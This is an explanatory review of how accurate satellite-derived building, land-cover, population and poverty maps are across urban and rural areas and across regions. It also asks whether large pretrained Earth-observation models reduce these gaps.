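The errors don't grow steadily as countries get poorer. All four products show too much building area in lower-middle-income countries, and three of them show too little everywhere else. Part of the excess may come from new construction. The hand-traced images date from 2010 to 2020, with a median of 2017, while TEMPO's map shows late 2023, so a house built in between counts as an error. But GBA's images are mostly from 2019 and its excess is nearly as large, so new construction probably doesn't explain all of it. Clouds may also contribute, because analysts couldn't trace buildings hidden by cloud, and a correct detection there counts as an overestimate.

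Lahrichi and colleagues also calculated R², which is 1 for a perfect map and 0 for one that does no better than giving every cell the average. TEMPO, GBA and Overture scored between 0.81 and 0.92 in the Americas and Oceania and between 0.57 and 0.77 in Africa and Asia. GHSL scored −0.37 in Africa, where it showed more than twice the true building area. The other three products scored highest in rich countries, but about as well in low-income countries as in upper-middle-income ones. The reference data include no samples from Europe.

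The three better products did worst in cities. TEMPO's R² was about 0.8 in the countryside and 0.69 in the most densely populated cells, and Overture's fell from about 0.67 to 0.46. R² is an awkward measure for comparing groups, though, because it measures a map's errors relative to how much the cells in a group vary. If two groups have errors of the same size, the one with more uniform cells gets a lower R².

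In *A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets* (September 2026), Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues report results that seem to show the opposite. They tested seven products in 135 study areas, many in the Global South. Their main score, F1, combines completeness with precision, the share of mapped buildings that are real. For gridded products, a cell counts as built-up if it contains at least 20 square metres of building. The F1 of these products rose strongly with building density, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.75. It was generally lowest below 20 buildings per square kilometre and highest above 300.

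Some of that pattern arises because F1 depends on how much of an area is built-up, even when a map's error rates are the same everywhere. Suppose a map correctly marks 90% of built-up cells and wrongly marks 10% of empty ones. In a town where 90 of 100 cells are built-up, it gets 81 right, misses nine and adds one false cell, for an F1 of 0.94. In a rural area where only ten of 100 cells are built-up, it gets nine right, misses one and adds nine false cells, for an F1 of 0.64. Rural users are still worse off despite the identical error rates, because half the cells the map marks as built-up there are empty.

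For products that outline individual buildings, accuracy depended less on building density and more on building size. GBA and 3D-GloBFP did worse in areas where the average building was under 80 square metres. Outlines that matched no real building were also smaller than correct ones, typically 58 to 72 square metres compared with 87 to 116. Overture had the best score of the three, with a median F1 of 0.79. However, some of the reference data came from volunteers who add their work to OpenStreetMap, which Overture includes, so Overture was partly tested against its own data.

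### How missed buildings become missed people

Annotators often miss the same kinds of house. Inness (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, gives examples from training labels for African cities, including an unlabelled house in Dar es Salaam and overlooked buildings near trees in Pointe-Noire. A model trained on such labels learns to miss similar roofs, and Inness warns that authorities who use the resulting map to plan flood or storm protection may never see those homes. If the missed roofs are of a kind common among low-income families, such as corrugated metal, most of the errors affect those families. In *Auditing Flood Vulnerability Geo-Intelligence Workflow for Biases* (2024), Masinde, Gevaert and colleagues examined a system that used AI to judge how vulnerable homes in Karonga, a district of Malawi, were to floods, and found that it introduced and amplified biases against houses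 made of certain materials.

Maps that miss homes can lead planners to underestimate how many people a disaster affects. Suppose a town and a group of villages each have a total of 1,000 homes and 5,000 people, and a map shows 900 of the town's homes but only 500 of the villages'. If a flood covers all the villages and a planner multiplies the mapped homes by five, the estimate is 2,500 people affected, half the true number. The same method would give 4,500 for the town.

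False detections can hide missed homes. If the map also mistakes 400 village sheds for homes, the planner's estimate rises to 4,500, which looks nearly right, but half of the families are still missing from the map that rescue teams carry. A similar pattern appeared in the comparison by Balogun and colleagues, where 3D-GloBFP came closest to the true total building area, with a median error of about −5%, but had the lowest F1 of the three outline products, 0.46.

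### Land cover in Chinese cities and their countryside

Errors in land-cover maps are usually wrong labels rather than missing objects. In *Segmenting across places*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) tested land-cover models on images with 30-centimetre pixels from six urban and six rural districts around Nanjing, Changzhou and Wuhan. The models sorted pixels into seven classes, such as road, water, forest and farmland. The score was intersection over union, averaged over the classes. For each class, this is the area that both the model and the reference assign to the class, divided by the area that either assigns to it.

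When the team shuffled the images from all twelve districts and held back some for testing, the models scored higher in rural areas. One network scored 0.64 in rural areas and 0.60 in urban areas, and another scored 0.63 and 0.60. The models recognised forest and farmland better in rural images, where these cover large continuous areas, and roads and water better in urban ones.

The order of the urban and rural scores reversed when Zhang and colleagues trained a model on eight districts and tested it on the other four. It scored 0.49 in the urban districts and 0.36 in the rural ones. They then tried two methods that also let the model learn from unlabelled images of the new districts. One widened the gap by raising the urban score by 0.037 and the rural score by only 0.010. The other changed both scores by about 0.01.

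The researchers think the likely cause is that rural districts look less like each other than urban ones do. A standard measure of the difference between two sets of images was 0.64 for the rural districts and 0.26 for the urban ones. Buildings in the unseen urban districts had familiar shapes and arrangements. In the example images, the model missed most of the rural buildings. However, there were only two unseen districts of each type, so an unusual landscape in one rural district could account for much of the gap.

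A further experiment suggests that rural land isn't harder to map in itself. The team trained a model on city images and tested it on rural ones from the same set of districts, and it scored 0.43. The score in the opposite direction was 0.44. Results differed widely between classes, though. Accuracy on roads fell by 41% when a city-trained model was tested on rural images, but by only 4% in the other direction. A score averaged over all classes is therefore a poor guide for someone who needs a road map for rural ambulances.

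Crop maps can have a similar weakness in difficult terrain, as in the South African deserts that Hossain and colleagues tested.

### Indian villages at night

Errors can also differ between groups of people in the same kind of countryside. In *Under the Radar*, Kondmann and Zhu (2021) used data on 525,255 Indian villages to estimate poverty and access to electricity from the brightness of night lights. They trained two simple models in some states, tested them in others, and checked whether the errors differed for scheduled castes and scheduled tribes, the official names for communities that India protects because of a history of exclusion.

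These communities are poorer on average, and a model may be wrong about poor villages in general, so a raw comparison of errors would have been misleading. Kondmann and Zhu therefore paired each village that had an above-median share of one of the communities with a village that had a below-median share but a similar location, population, poverty rate and access to electricity. Any remaining difference in error would come from something other than those traits.

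Relative to the matched villages, the models overestimated poverty by 1.1 to 1.2 percentage points in villages with many scheduled-tribe residents and underestimated electrification by about one point. In villages with many scheduled-caste residents, they underestimated poverty by 0.3 to 0.4 points and overestimated electrification by 0.1 to 0.3 points, again relative to matched villages. An aid programme using these estimates would tend to favour the tribal villages and pass over some scheduled-caste ones.

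Kondmann and Zhu suggest that tribal villages may receive less public lighting than equally poor villages elsewhere, which would make them look poorer from space. Scheduled castes live in most villages, often near better-lit neighbours, and the satellite's blurred images may spread that light over them. Kondmann and Zhu tested neither explanation.

These effects are small compared with the average poverty rate of 35%. The models explained only 19% and 32% of the variation in poverty between villages, so for any single village the ordinary error is much larger than the bias. The poverty rates used as ground truth were also estimates, calculated from what households owned. The method may understate the gap for tribes, because more than half of the villages had no tribal residents and a village with only a few could therefore count as above the median.

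### Population grids

Censuses report how many people live in an administrative area, such as a district, while a disaster planner needs to know how many live on a particular floodplain. Gridded population datasets try to bridge this gap by dividing the land into cells, usually 100 metres or a kilometre across, and giving each cell a share of the census count. The simplest method spreads people evenly over the area. Most datasets instead give each cell a weight, based on satellite maps of buildings, night lights or other clues, and calculate

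people in cell = census count for the area × weight of cell ÷ sum of all weights in the area.

In the flooded district from earlier, the census counts 10,000 people and the map shows 1,400 homes, so each mapped home gets about 7.1 people. The villages get 3,571 people instead of 5,000, and the town gets 6,429. The district's total is still right, but 1,429 villagers are counted in the town. Errors in the building map pass directly into the population grid. Sekara, Martini and colleagues report in *Uncovering large inconsistencies between machine learning derived gridded settlement datasets* that settlement maps of this kind differ widely from one another.

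Checking a grid against the census proves little when the grid came from the census. Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, found an independent count in dam projects. When a reservoir floods a valley, the authorities record how many people they resettle. The team took these figures for 307 reservoirs in 35 countries, laid the outline of each reservoir over grids from several years before the dam's completion, and added up the people inside. All five grids fell short:

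| | Shortfall against resettlement counts |
|---|---|
| WorldPop | 53% |
| GWP | 65% |
| GRUMP | 67% |
| LandScan | 68% |
| GHS-POP | 84% |

The shortfall did not clearly depend on a country's income. WorldPop's shortfall shrank from about 80% in its 2000 grid to 32% in its 2010 grid. Because all five grids fell short, Láng-Ritter and colleagues suspect that the main cause is the national censuses that all the grids use, which miss people in remote places. They also point out that satellite images are often too coarse to show hamlets. They acknowledge that the 307 valleys are not a representative sample, yet write that even the best dataset underestimates the rural population by half.

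Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Billions uncounted?* that this shortfall, taken literally, would mean between 1 and 2.6 billion uncounted people. They argue that most of it comes from grids putting people in the wrong place rather than leaving them out. As in the example above, grids typically assign the residents of a small settlement to a larger one nearby, which leaves the rural total intact.

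Timing may add to the apparent shortfall. The Brombachsee reservoir in Germany took almost 30 years to complete, and the authorities bought the settlements early on. The residents had left by the date of the population grid, but the resettlement figure still included them. Láng-Ritter and colleagues had repeated their test with grids from 10 to 14 years before completion and got similar results, which partly answers this objection but doesn't cover a project as long as Brombachsee. Koebe and colleagues expect the problem to be common but give details only for Germany.

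Some of their other objections matter less for the main figures. They note that only about 13 people lived at another German site, so an estimate of seven or eight would look like a large percentage error. That is a good reason to ignore the result for Germany, which is based on three dams. But the main figures add up people over all the valleys before calculating a percentage, so tiny sites hardly affect them. They also question a correction that raised every grid's count by 23% to make up for reservoir outlines that were too small. The correction makes the shortfalls smaller, so dropping it would strengthen the original finding.

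Their point about China is more serious. China has 203 of the 307 valleys. Without them, the average shortfall across the five grids stays similar, but the individual grids change greatly. GRUMP's shortfall falls from 67% to 12%, while WorldPop's rises from 53% to 71%. The recommendation by Láng-Ritter and colleagues to use WorldPop for global studies therefore depends heavily on the Chinese valleys.

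A second reply came from a group that includes the makers of four of the five grids. WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation* lists contributors from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, WorldPop and a centre at Columbia University. They too distinguish between people missing from the grids and people mapped in the wrong place, and they estimate that slight misplacements caused by reservoirs affect less than 2% of the world's rural population. They know the data well, but they are also defending their own products.

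The dam test can't distinguish between the two explanations, because it covers only the flooded valleys. Comparing the grid with independent counts for the surrounding districts could. If the grid shows too many people next to the valley, it has misplaced them, and if its total for the whole district is too low, the census probably missed them. Misplacement would still matter to a flood planner, who needs to know how many people live in the valley itself.

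### Gaps that recur and gaps that change direction

Small and scattered buildings are a source of error in most of these studies. They account for a disproportionate share of the false outlines in the test by Balogun and colleagues, and Zhang's model missed most rural buildings in new districts. Both sides of the dispute over population grids accept that satellite maps have missed hamlets. Building maps are also fairly consistently more accurate in rich countries, but the dam test showed no such advantage.

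Whether a map shows too much or too little is harder to pin down. Two of the comparisons share four products, and three of the four change sign:

| Error in building area | Lahrichi and colleagues | Balogun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TEMPO | −7% | +15% |
| GBA | −11% | +12% |
| Overture | −21% | +9% |
| GHSL | +29% | +54% |

Differences in the reference data probably explain some of this. The analysts who made Lahrichi's reference data traced every visible part of a building, including the walls when the satellite looked from an angle, which makes the true area seem larger and the maps seem too low. Lahrichi and colleagues also pooled all their cells, while Balogun and colleagues took the median of their study areas. An error of 10% or 20% is therefore too small to show whether a map is biased high or low without a check in the country concerned. GHSL's overestimate is large enough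 that it would remain with different reference data.

The studies disagree about urban and rural accuracy partly because they measured different things. F1 measures how well a map identifies which grid cells contain buildings, which is easy where nearly every cell does. R² measures how well it estimates the building area in each cell, which the maps do poorly in crowded cities. F1 is therefore more useful to a rescue team looking for hamlets, and R² to an analyst estimating a city's energy use.

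GHSL shows too much building area in thinly populated places, but GHS-POP, the population grid from the same European programme, had the largest shortfall of people in the dam valleys. Both can be true if the building map overstates the size of the settlements it detects and misses hamlets altogether, since GHS-POP places people only where that map shows buildings. The tests also cover different years, as Lahrichi and colleagues tested a map for 2020 and the dam test stopped at 2010.

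## Do satellite poverty maps misjudge who is poor?

Satellite poverty maps rank places across a whole country by wealth fairly well, but they are much less reliable for comparing only urban districts or only villages. They also distort the balance between urban and rural areas. In the main study of this problem, which covered ten countries, an aid programme guided by such a map would select slightly too few rural places in eight countries and too few urban places in the other two.

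### From a household survey to a map

A poverty map begins with a household survey. Income is hard to record where many people farm for themselves or trade informally, so researchers often ask households what they own and combine the answers into a wealth index. They usually set each item's weight with principal components analysis, which finds the combination of items that varies most between households. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, built such an index for Mexico from twelve items, including a car, a refrigerator and hot water. The International Wealth Index, used in many African studies, runs from 0 for a household with none of the listed assets to 100 for one with all of them. Researchers average the index over the surveyed households in each village or neighbourhood and use the average as the label.

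Aiken and colleagues then converted satellite images into numbers using MOSAIKS, a system that provides ready-made numerical features for image tiles one kilometre across. It passes thousands of small filters over each tile and records how strongly each filter responds. The filters' weights are random and untrained, so the same 4,000 features can serve for any country and any task.

Ridge regression then links the features to the wealth index:

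predicted wealth = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₀₀x₄₀₀₀ + constant

The x's are the features of a place and the w's are weights. The method chooses the weights that minimise the sum of the squared errors plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Nine of the ten countries had fewer training places than features, so without the penalty λ the model could fit the surveyed places exactly and still predict badly elsewhere. The developers then apply the weights to all the places that no survey team visited.

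The wealth index is itself an imperfect guide to poverty. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) compared an asset index for Sri Lanka with official estimates of how many people consume too little. Only 17 of the 25 poorest divisions by consumption, out of 331 in total, were also among the 25 poorest by assets. A model that reproduced the asset index perfectly would still have missed the other eight.

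### Ten countries, scored as a whole and in parts

Aiken and colleagues used Demographic and Health Surveys for Colombia, Honduras, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines. They used a large government survey for Mexico, estimates of consumption in towns and groups of villages for India, and household income for the United States. In each country they trained a model on a random 75% of the places and tested it on the rest, averaging the results over 100 random splits.

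Their main score was the rank correlation, which is 1 when the model puts places in exactly the right order of wealth and 0 when its order is unrelated to the true one. They also simulated an aid programme that selects the fifth of places with the lowest predicted wealth, and counted how many of the true poorest fifth it found. Picking places at random would find 20%. The ranges below run from the worst country to the best:

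| | Whole country | Urban places only | Rural places only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.71 to 0.83 | 0.51 to 0.74 | 0.40 to 0.82 |
| Share of the poorest fifth found | 54% to 71% | 46% to 65% | 38% to 73% |

In every country, the rank correlation fell by more than 0.09 in urban places, rural places or both. The models ranked urban places better than rural ones in Colombia, Peru and the United States, and rural places better in the other seven countries. Even the national programme missed 29% to 46% of the places it was meant to reach.

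Part of the drop occurs because rank correlation, like R², falls when the places being compared are more alike, and places within a city or within the countryside usually differ less in wealth than places across a whole country. A lower rank correlation among villages therefore doesn't prove that the model makes larger errors there.

Wealth predictions from phone records are also less accurate within urban or rural areas than across a whole country. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) predicted people's wealth from records of calls, texts and other phone use. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, which had nationally representative surveys, the correlation between predicted and true wealth was 0.44 to 0.60 nationwide, 0.33 to 0.51 among urban people and 0.32 to 0.37 among rural people. Phone records contain no pictures of buildings, so how a place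 looks from above can't be the only cause of the drop. But they do include location, so a phone model can also learn to distinguish urban from rural areas.

None of this helps an official who runs a programme only in cities. That official needs the map to rank city districts correctly by poverty, and the national score overstates how well it does so.

### Who gains and who loses in the simulated programme

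Aiken and colleagues also checked whether the simulated national programme divided its aid correctly between urban and rural areas. They compared the rural share of the places the map selected with the rural share of the poorest places according to the surveys. The second column below gives the rank correlation between true wealth and being urban.

| | Wealth and being urban | Rural share by survey | Rural share by map | Difference in points |
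|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 0.72 | 88.9% | 84.7% | −4.2 |
| Honduras | 0.75 | 99.7% | 96.3% | −3.5 |
| India | 0.30 | 100.0% | 99.3% | −0.7 |
| Indonesia | 0.72 | 97.8% | 96.5% | −1.3 |
| Kenya | 0.60 | 90.9% | 87.6% | −3.3 |
| Mexico | 0.51 | 90.2% | 88.5% | −1.7 |
| Nigeria | 0.58 | 93.1% | 90.7% | −2.4 |
| Peru | 0.77 | 97.4% | 92.4% | −4.9 |
| Philippines | 0.53 | 90.3% | 93.6% | +3.3 |
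| United States | 0.28 | 50.0% | 52.1% | +2.1 |

The differences are small compared with the share of poor places that the programme missed. A map can get the balance between town and country almost right and still lead a programme to choose many of the wrong villages.

However, a gap of a few percentage points can be large relative to the smaller group's share. In the Philippines, urban places made up 9.7% of the true poorest fifth but 6.4% of the places the map selected, about a third less. In Peru, they made up 2.6% of the true poorest fifth but 7.6% of the places selected, almost three times as much.

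Aiken and colleagues attribute the pattern to two opposing kinds of error. One makes villages look richer than they are, and the other does the same for poor city districts.

### Shrinkage toward the mean

Models that minimise average error tend to make predictions that are closer to the average than the truth is. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, describe this shrinkage with a straight line:

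prediction = k × truth + m

Here k is a number between 0 and 1, and m is a constant. If k is 0.6 and m is 16 on an index from 0 to 100, the model predicts 0.6 × 10 + 16 = 22 for a village with a true score of 10, and 0.6 × 80 + 16 = 64 for a city district with a true score of 80. The prediction is correct for a place at 40, and every other prediction is two-fifths closer to 40 than the true score. The true difference of 70 points between the village and the district shrinks to 42.

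Shrinkage happens because places with different levels of wealth can look alike in a satellite image. If a hundred similar images come from places with scores between 5 and 35, the single prediction with the smallest squared error is their average score, which is too high for the poorest places and too low for the richest. Shrinkage is strongest for rare values. In an example from Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, an image suggests a score of 80, but the training data contain one such place and thousands with scores around 70, so the model predicts something nearer 70.

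An accurate model also shrinks its predictions. If the places a model predicts at 30 average 30, and the same holds at every other level, then k equals the model's R². Published poverty models have an R² of roughly 0.56 to 0.76, so a k of 0.6 is ordinary. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud plotted their model's predictions for African survey clusters held out of training, and the model overestimated the wealth of the poorer clusters and underestimated that of the richer ones. Aiken and colleagues found a similar pattern in their ten countries, where the models predicted too much wealth in rural areas and too little in urban ones.

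Shrinkage matters most when a programme uses a fixed poverty line. With the numbers above and a line at 20, the village with a true score of 10 gets no aid because its mapped score is 22. Only places with a true score below 6.7 would have a mapped score under the line.

A programme that selects the poorest fifth of places is less affected by shrinkage, because shrinkage along an exact line keeps every place in the same order. Real predictions scatter around the line, however, which changes the order. Where nearly all of the poorest places are rural, these mistakes can hardly change the urban-rural mix of the selection except by replacing villages with towns. In Honduras, 99.7% of the true poorest fifth were rural, so there were almost no poor urban places to miss but many urban places that could be wrongly included.

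### Built-up land as a stand-in for wealth

The other error comes from the urban-rural proxy, the use of visible built-up land as a sign of wealth. This works reasonably well in most countries, because towns are richer than villages on average, but it fails for poor people who live in built-up areas. Suppose villages average 25 on the index and city districts average 60. A model that relies on built-up land alone would predict 60 for a crowded city district whose true score is 15, and rank it above a typical village. A programme for the poorest fifth would then send its aid to the countryside.

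Aiken and colleagues tested how closely an urban detector could match their wealth model. They trained a second model on the same image features to predict only whether a place was urban, then used its output as a wealth score. In Honduras, this detector ranked places by wealth with a correlation of 0.75, against 0.82 for the wealth model. The correlations were 0.71 and 0.78 in Indonesia and 0.74 and 0.83 in Peru. The detector did much worse in Mexico, at 0.57 against 0.83, and was hardly useful in India and the United States, at about 0.25 against more than 0.7.

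Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of a national score comes from the difference between urban and rural areas. In Colombia, whether a place is urban explains 59% of the variation in wealth, and the satellite model's R² is 0.70. If the model gets the average urban and rural levels about right, it explains only 11 of the remaining 41 percentage points, or about a quarter of the variation within urban and within rural areas. The same calculation for the United States gives nearly half, because being urban explains only 8% of the variation there.

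Models that treat built-up land as a sign of wealth are likely to do the most harm where towns are poor. Mann (2026), in *Sub-Saharan Towns Poorer Than Countryside*, reports on a World Bank study of 13 Sub-Saharan African countries, in which average-sized towns had 10% lower real spending than rural areas and a poverty rate 4.6 percentage points higher. Such models would rank those towns as richer than the surrounding villages. Better images wouldn't necessarily correct this, because the usual training labels measure assets and the World Bank measured spending. Town households may own more electrical goods than villagers and still have less to spend.

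### What random error can and can't explain

Any inaccurate map will misallocate some aid, so Aiken and colleagues tested whether satellite maps do so in a distinctive way. For comparison, they built a "noised-wealth baseline" by adding random noise to each place's true wealth, enough to match the average size of the satellite model's errors. The noise was unrelated to whether a place was urban. They then ran the same aid programme on these noisy scores.

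In the Philippines and the United States, rural areas received too little aid under the noisy scores but too much under the satellite map. General inaccuracy therefore can't explain the satellite map's bias in those two countries. The bias must come from the particular errors the satellite model makes, and one plausible explanation is that it misses the urban poor.

In the other eight countries, the noisy scores and the satellite map erred in the same direction, so the test doesn't show a bias specific to satellite maps there. The noisy scores usually misplaced rural areas by more than the satellite map did, possibly because the urban-rural proxy also affected the map in these countries and partly cancelled the other error. If so, a map can be nearly balanced while making both errors, and correcting only one could make it less balanced.

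Rural areas lost aid even when the scores were true wealth plus noise, which spreads scores out and does not compress them. Scatter without shrinkage is therefore enough to cause the loss in a programme that selects by rank.

The evidence that these two mechanisms explain the differences between countries is weaker. Aiken and colleagues argue that aid shifts towards rural areas in countries where wealth and urbanisation are weakly linked, but India and Mexico have weaker links than the Philippines and show the opposite shift. The team also compared 100 random splits within each country. In the United States, more aid went to rural areas in splits where predicted wealth followed predicted urbanisation more closely, with a correlation of 0.47. The correlation was 0.19 in the Philippines and between −0.11 and 0.12 everywhere else. For shrinkage, Kenya had a correlation of −0.31, and no other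 country had one stronger than 0.13 in either direction. With 100 splits, a correlation weaker than about 0.2 could easily be chance. Both mechanisms are well grounded in theory, and the noised-wealth baseline supports an error specific to satellite predictions in two countries, but nobody has shown how much each mechanism contributes in the rest.

### Newer and more accurate models

There is no good evidence that better overall accuracy has closed the gaps within cities and within the countryside. Most newer projects score their models on all places together, and a model can raise its national score without closing these gaps, just by getting better at distinguishing urban areas from rural ones.

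Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, trained a model on time series of Landsat images and night lights for about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. Its R² of 0.75 is near the top of the published range. With the poverty line set at 20 on the International Wealth Index, the model misclassified 20% of the neighbourhoods below the line as above it, and 13% of those above the line as below it. The average score in the data is about 32, so shrinkage toward the average would push the predicted scores of poor neighbourhoods up across the line, which fits their higher error rate.

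The researchers also calculated a range for each neighbourhood that should contain its true score 90% of the time. The median range was 28.7 points wide. Centred on the average, a range that wide stretches from households with basic floors and few possessions to households with televisions and refrigerators. The researchers simulated an aid programme that, when the model is too uncertain, surveys a place before deciding. Many of the places that needed a survey were in cities or on their edges, and some were rural pockets. The places the programme could safely approve without a survey were mostly poor rural areas. This is roughly what one would expect if the model has trouble identifying the urban poor, but the researchers did not report separate error rates for urban and rural areas.

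Two other recent projects also scored their models without separating urban from rural places. The model in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) outperformed several other pretrained models in Kenya, Nigeria and Bangladesh, with an average R² of 0.66. The models in *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (Pettersson and Daoud, 2025) reached an R² of at most 0.57 across 25 African countries.

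Pettersson and Daoud also tried to account for the survey programme shifting its published coordinates. They spread each wealth score over all the nearby settlements that might be the true location, but R² fell from 0.55 to 0.47. The adjustment may have failed because their list of settlements was incomplete and probably favoured larger or better-connected places.

Separate urban and rural scores would cost these teams little, because the Demographic and Health Surveys label every cluster as one or the other.

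Algama and colleagues reported separate urban and rural results for a map of Sri Lanka's 13,985 smallest administrative units. Their model combined satellite data with phone records from two operators. Across the country, the map's rank correlation with the asset index was 0.85. In tests on held-out districts, it was 0.76 among rural units but only 0.52 among urban ones. The training labels may be part of the reason. The team marked a unit as poor if its asset index fell below a fixed cut-off, and all 1,925 units below it were rural, so the model had no examples of poor urban units to learn from. Sri Lanka's cities do contain poor people, but the asset index, averaged over a whole unit, did not identify them. Urban units may also differ too little on the index for any model to rank them well.

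The same study examined places that differ in wealth from their surroundings, such as a poor neighbourhood in a rich district. Errors were 10.8% larger in the third of units that differed most from their eight nearest neighbours than in the third that differed least. The group that differed most includes rich enclaves as well as poor ones, and the rank correlation between difference and error across all units was weak, at 0.08. The link was somewhat stronger when the model used satellite data alone than when it used phone records alone. Satellite measures such as vegetation and settlement density may change too gradually to mark the edge of a poor neighbourhood, but the team couldn't confirm this explanation. Adding features that recorded how each unit's satellite data differed from its neighbours' barely changed the results.

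Tests inside cities point to a similar limit. *Slum Detection and Density Mapping with AlphaEarth Foundations* (2026) tested features from AlphaEarth, a Google DeepMind model that summarises each ten-metre square of land in 64 numbers a year. In twelve cities, the features predicted well whether a pixel contained any slum, but not the density of slum within the pixels that had some. The R² for density was negative in all twelve cities, with a median of −2.00, so the predictions were worse than giving every such pixel the average.

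Renninger (2026), in *AlphaEarth distinguishes cities but compresses urban variation*, offers a possible reason why such features might do badly in poor countries. In a sample of 1,000 cities, the AlphaEarth features varied more within the centres of cities in more developed countries, by about 14% for each standard deviation of national development. Cities in poorer countries had less contrast in vegetation and texture, and accounting for this removed almost all of the difference. The model may therefore be recording real uniformity in how these cities look from above. Either way, the features hold less information for telling one district from another, although Renninger did not use them to predict wealth.

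The problem also appeared in one small test in a rich country. *Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space* (2026) predicted income in six American metropolitan areas and was less accurate in the denser ones, but six areas are too few to establish a pattern.

Information that doesn't depend on how buildings look may help more. A crowded district with few services nearby can look just as built-up from above as one with many. *Learning Multidimensional Urban Poverty Representation with Satellite Imagery* (2025) describes a model of poverty within cities that includes distances to urban services. When the researchers removed each type of information in turn from a model for Cambodia, its predictions worsened most without these distances. In the capital, services within two kilometres were the most useful for predicting poverty.

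## Do large pretrained Earth-observation models reduce the bias?

Large pretrained models usually raise accuracy, but there is little evidence that they narrow the accuracy gaps between regions. A model adapted with labels from one country can fail almost completely in another. In one test, pretrained features did much better than simple ones on large fields in the United States but slightly worse on small fields in India.

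### How pretraining works

To pretrain a model by having it fill in hidden parts of images, developers first cut each image into small squares. An encoder, the large part of the model that they will keep, turns the visible squares into lists of numbers. A smaller decoder uses those numbers to guess the hidden pixels. Training lowers

loss = average over the hidden pixels of (true value − guessed value)².

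Good guesses require the encoder to learn regularities, such as that a river continues across a gap. Developers then discard the decoder and use the encoder's output for a place, called an embedding, as input for other tasks.

A frozen encoder needs few labels because only the output layer is trained. The version of Prithvi-EO-2.0 that Hossain and colleagues tested has about 300 million weights and produces 1,024 numbers per image. An output layer that sorts images into ten land-cover types adds only about 10,000 weights. But if the encoder produces nearly the same numbers for a desert crop and for bare soil, no output layer can tell them apart. Fine-tuning, which also adjusts the encoder, can correct this but requires more labels and computing. *OlmoEarth* (2025) notes that users of AlphaEarth cannot fine-tune it because Google released only the embeddings, not the model.

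Developers also differ widely in which images they choose for pretraining. *Pretrain Where?* (Kaur, Purohit and colleagues, 2026) lists the main approaches. SeCo and CROMA used images from around city centres, while Prithvi-EO-2.0 used a sample balanced across types of land cover. SatlasNet's images come disproportionately from the Global North, and several other projects sampled the land on an even grid.

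### Two opposite expectations

Mai, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Foundation Models for Geospatial Artificial Intelligence*, argued that foundation models suffer more from geographic bias than models built for one task. Foundation models are trained on huge datasets, which overrepresented regions are likely to dominate. Their size and complexity make biases harder to find and remove, and any model adapted from a biased foundation model can inherit the bias.

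Their examples came from language models. ChatGPT mistook a question about San Jose in Batangas, Philippines, for one about San Jose, California, which appears far more often in text. The argument about dominant regions applies less directly to satellite images, since developers can sample the whole planet evenly, but the argument about inheritance applies fully, especially to frozen encoders and ready-made embeddings.

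Some researchers hoped that a model pretrained on images from around the world would learn physical features that are the same in every country, such as how a crop greens and fades, and so depend less on where its labels came from. *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* (2026) describes this hope for African farming, where labels are scarce.

### Does balanced pretraining data help?

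Kaur and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining data by pretraining the same model, SatMAE, seven times on 700,000 images. Six of the training sets each came from a single continent, and the seventh drew equally on all six continents. They then adapted each version to global tasks with fewer than 5,000 labels. These tasks included recognising types of site, such as solar farms and swimming pools, in the Functional Map of the World (fMoW) dataset, and estimating population density.

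| Source of pretraining images | Site accuracy, frozen encoder | Site accuracy, fine-tuned | Population R², frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 33% | 66% | 0.23 |
| North America | 32% | 63% | 0.22 |
| South America | 27% | 62% | 0.20 |
| Asia | 27% | 60% | 0.20 |
| All six equally | 23% | 54% | 0.17 |
| Oceania | 23% | 46% | 0.14 |
| Africa | 15% | 30% | 0.08 |
| No pretraining | 12% | 22% | 0.03 |

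Pretraining on Europe alone beat pretraining on the whole world, even though the test images came equally from every continent. European pretraining also did at least as well as local pretraining on every continent except North America. After fine-tuning on 700,000 labelled images instead of 5,000, the best and worst models still differed by more than ten percentage points.

The team's likeliest explanation is the variety within each image. Across ten pretraining datasets, including three that others had published, the spread of pixel values within an image had a correlation of 0.84 with performance. The correlations for the mix of continents, biomes or land cover were only 0.30 to 0.43, which could easily be chance with ten datasets. The African images had the least internal variety, so giving Africa a sixth of the balanced set may have made that set weaker for training. African images could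 still be useful for pretraining if a developer chose the more varied ones.

The experiment also helps show whether adapted models inherit a regional bias from pretraining. If they did so in a simple way, the model pretrained on European images should have done best on European tests, but all the models scored highest on African sites and lowest on European ones. This isn't good evidence that they work better in Africa, because the team used the 20 most common types of site in each continent, and the African set may have been easier. More usefully, the ranking of the pretraining sets hardly changed from one continent to the next.

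These results come from one model design, and an earlier paper by four of the same five researchers suggests the opposite. *How Does the Spatial Distribution of Pre-training Data Affect Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2025) tested two models and found that pretraining on balanced global data often worked better than pretraining on data from particular regions. It also suggested that the best sampling method may depend on the model. Until someone repeats both experiments on more model designs, developers can't assume that geographically even coverage will help or hurt.

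### Bias scores for finished models

Wang and colleagues compared finished models using several bias scores. On the score for how unevenly a model's successes and failures are distributed in space, they report much lower values for foundation models than for models built for one task. This would support the hopeful view that large pretrained models reduce bias.

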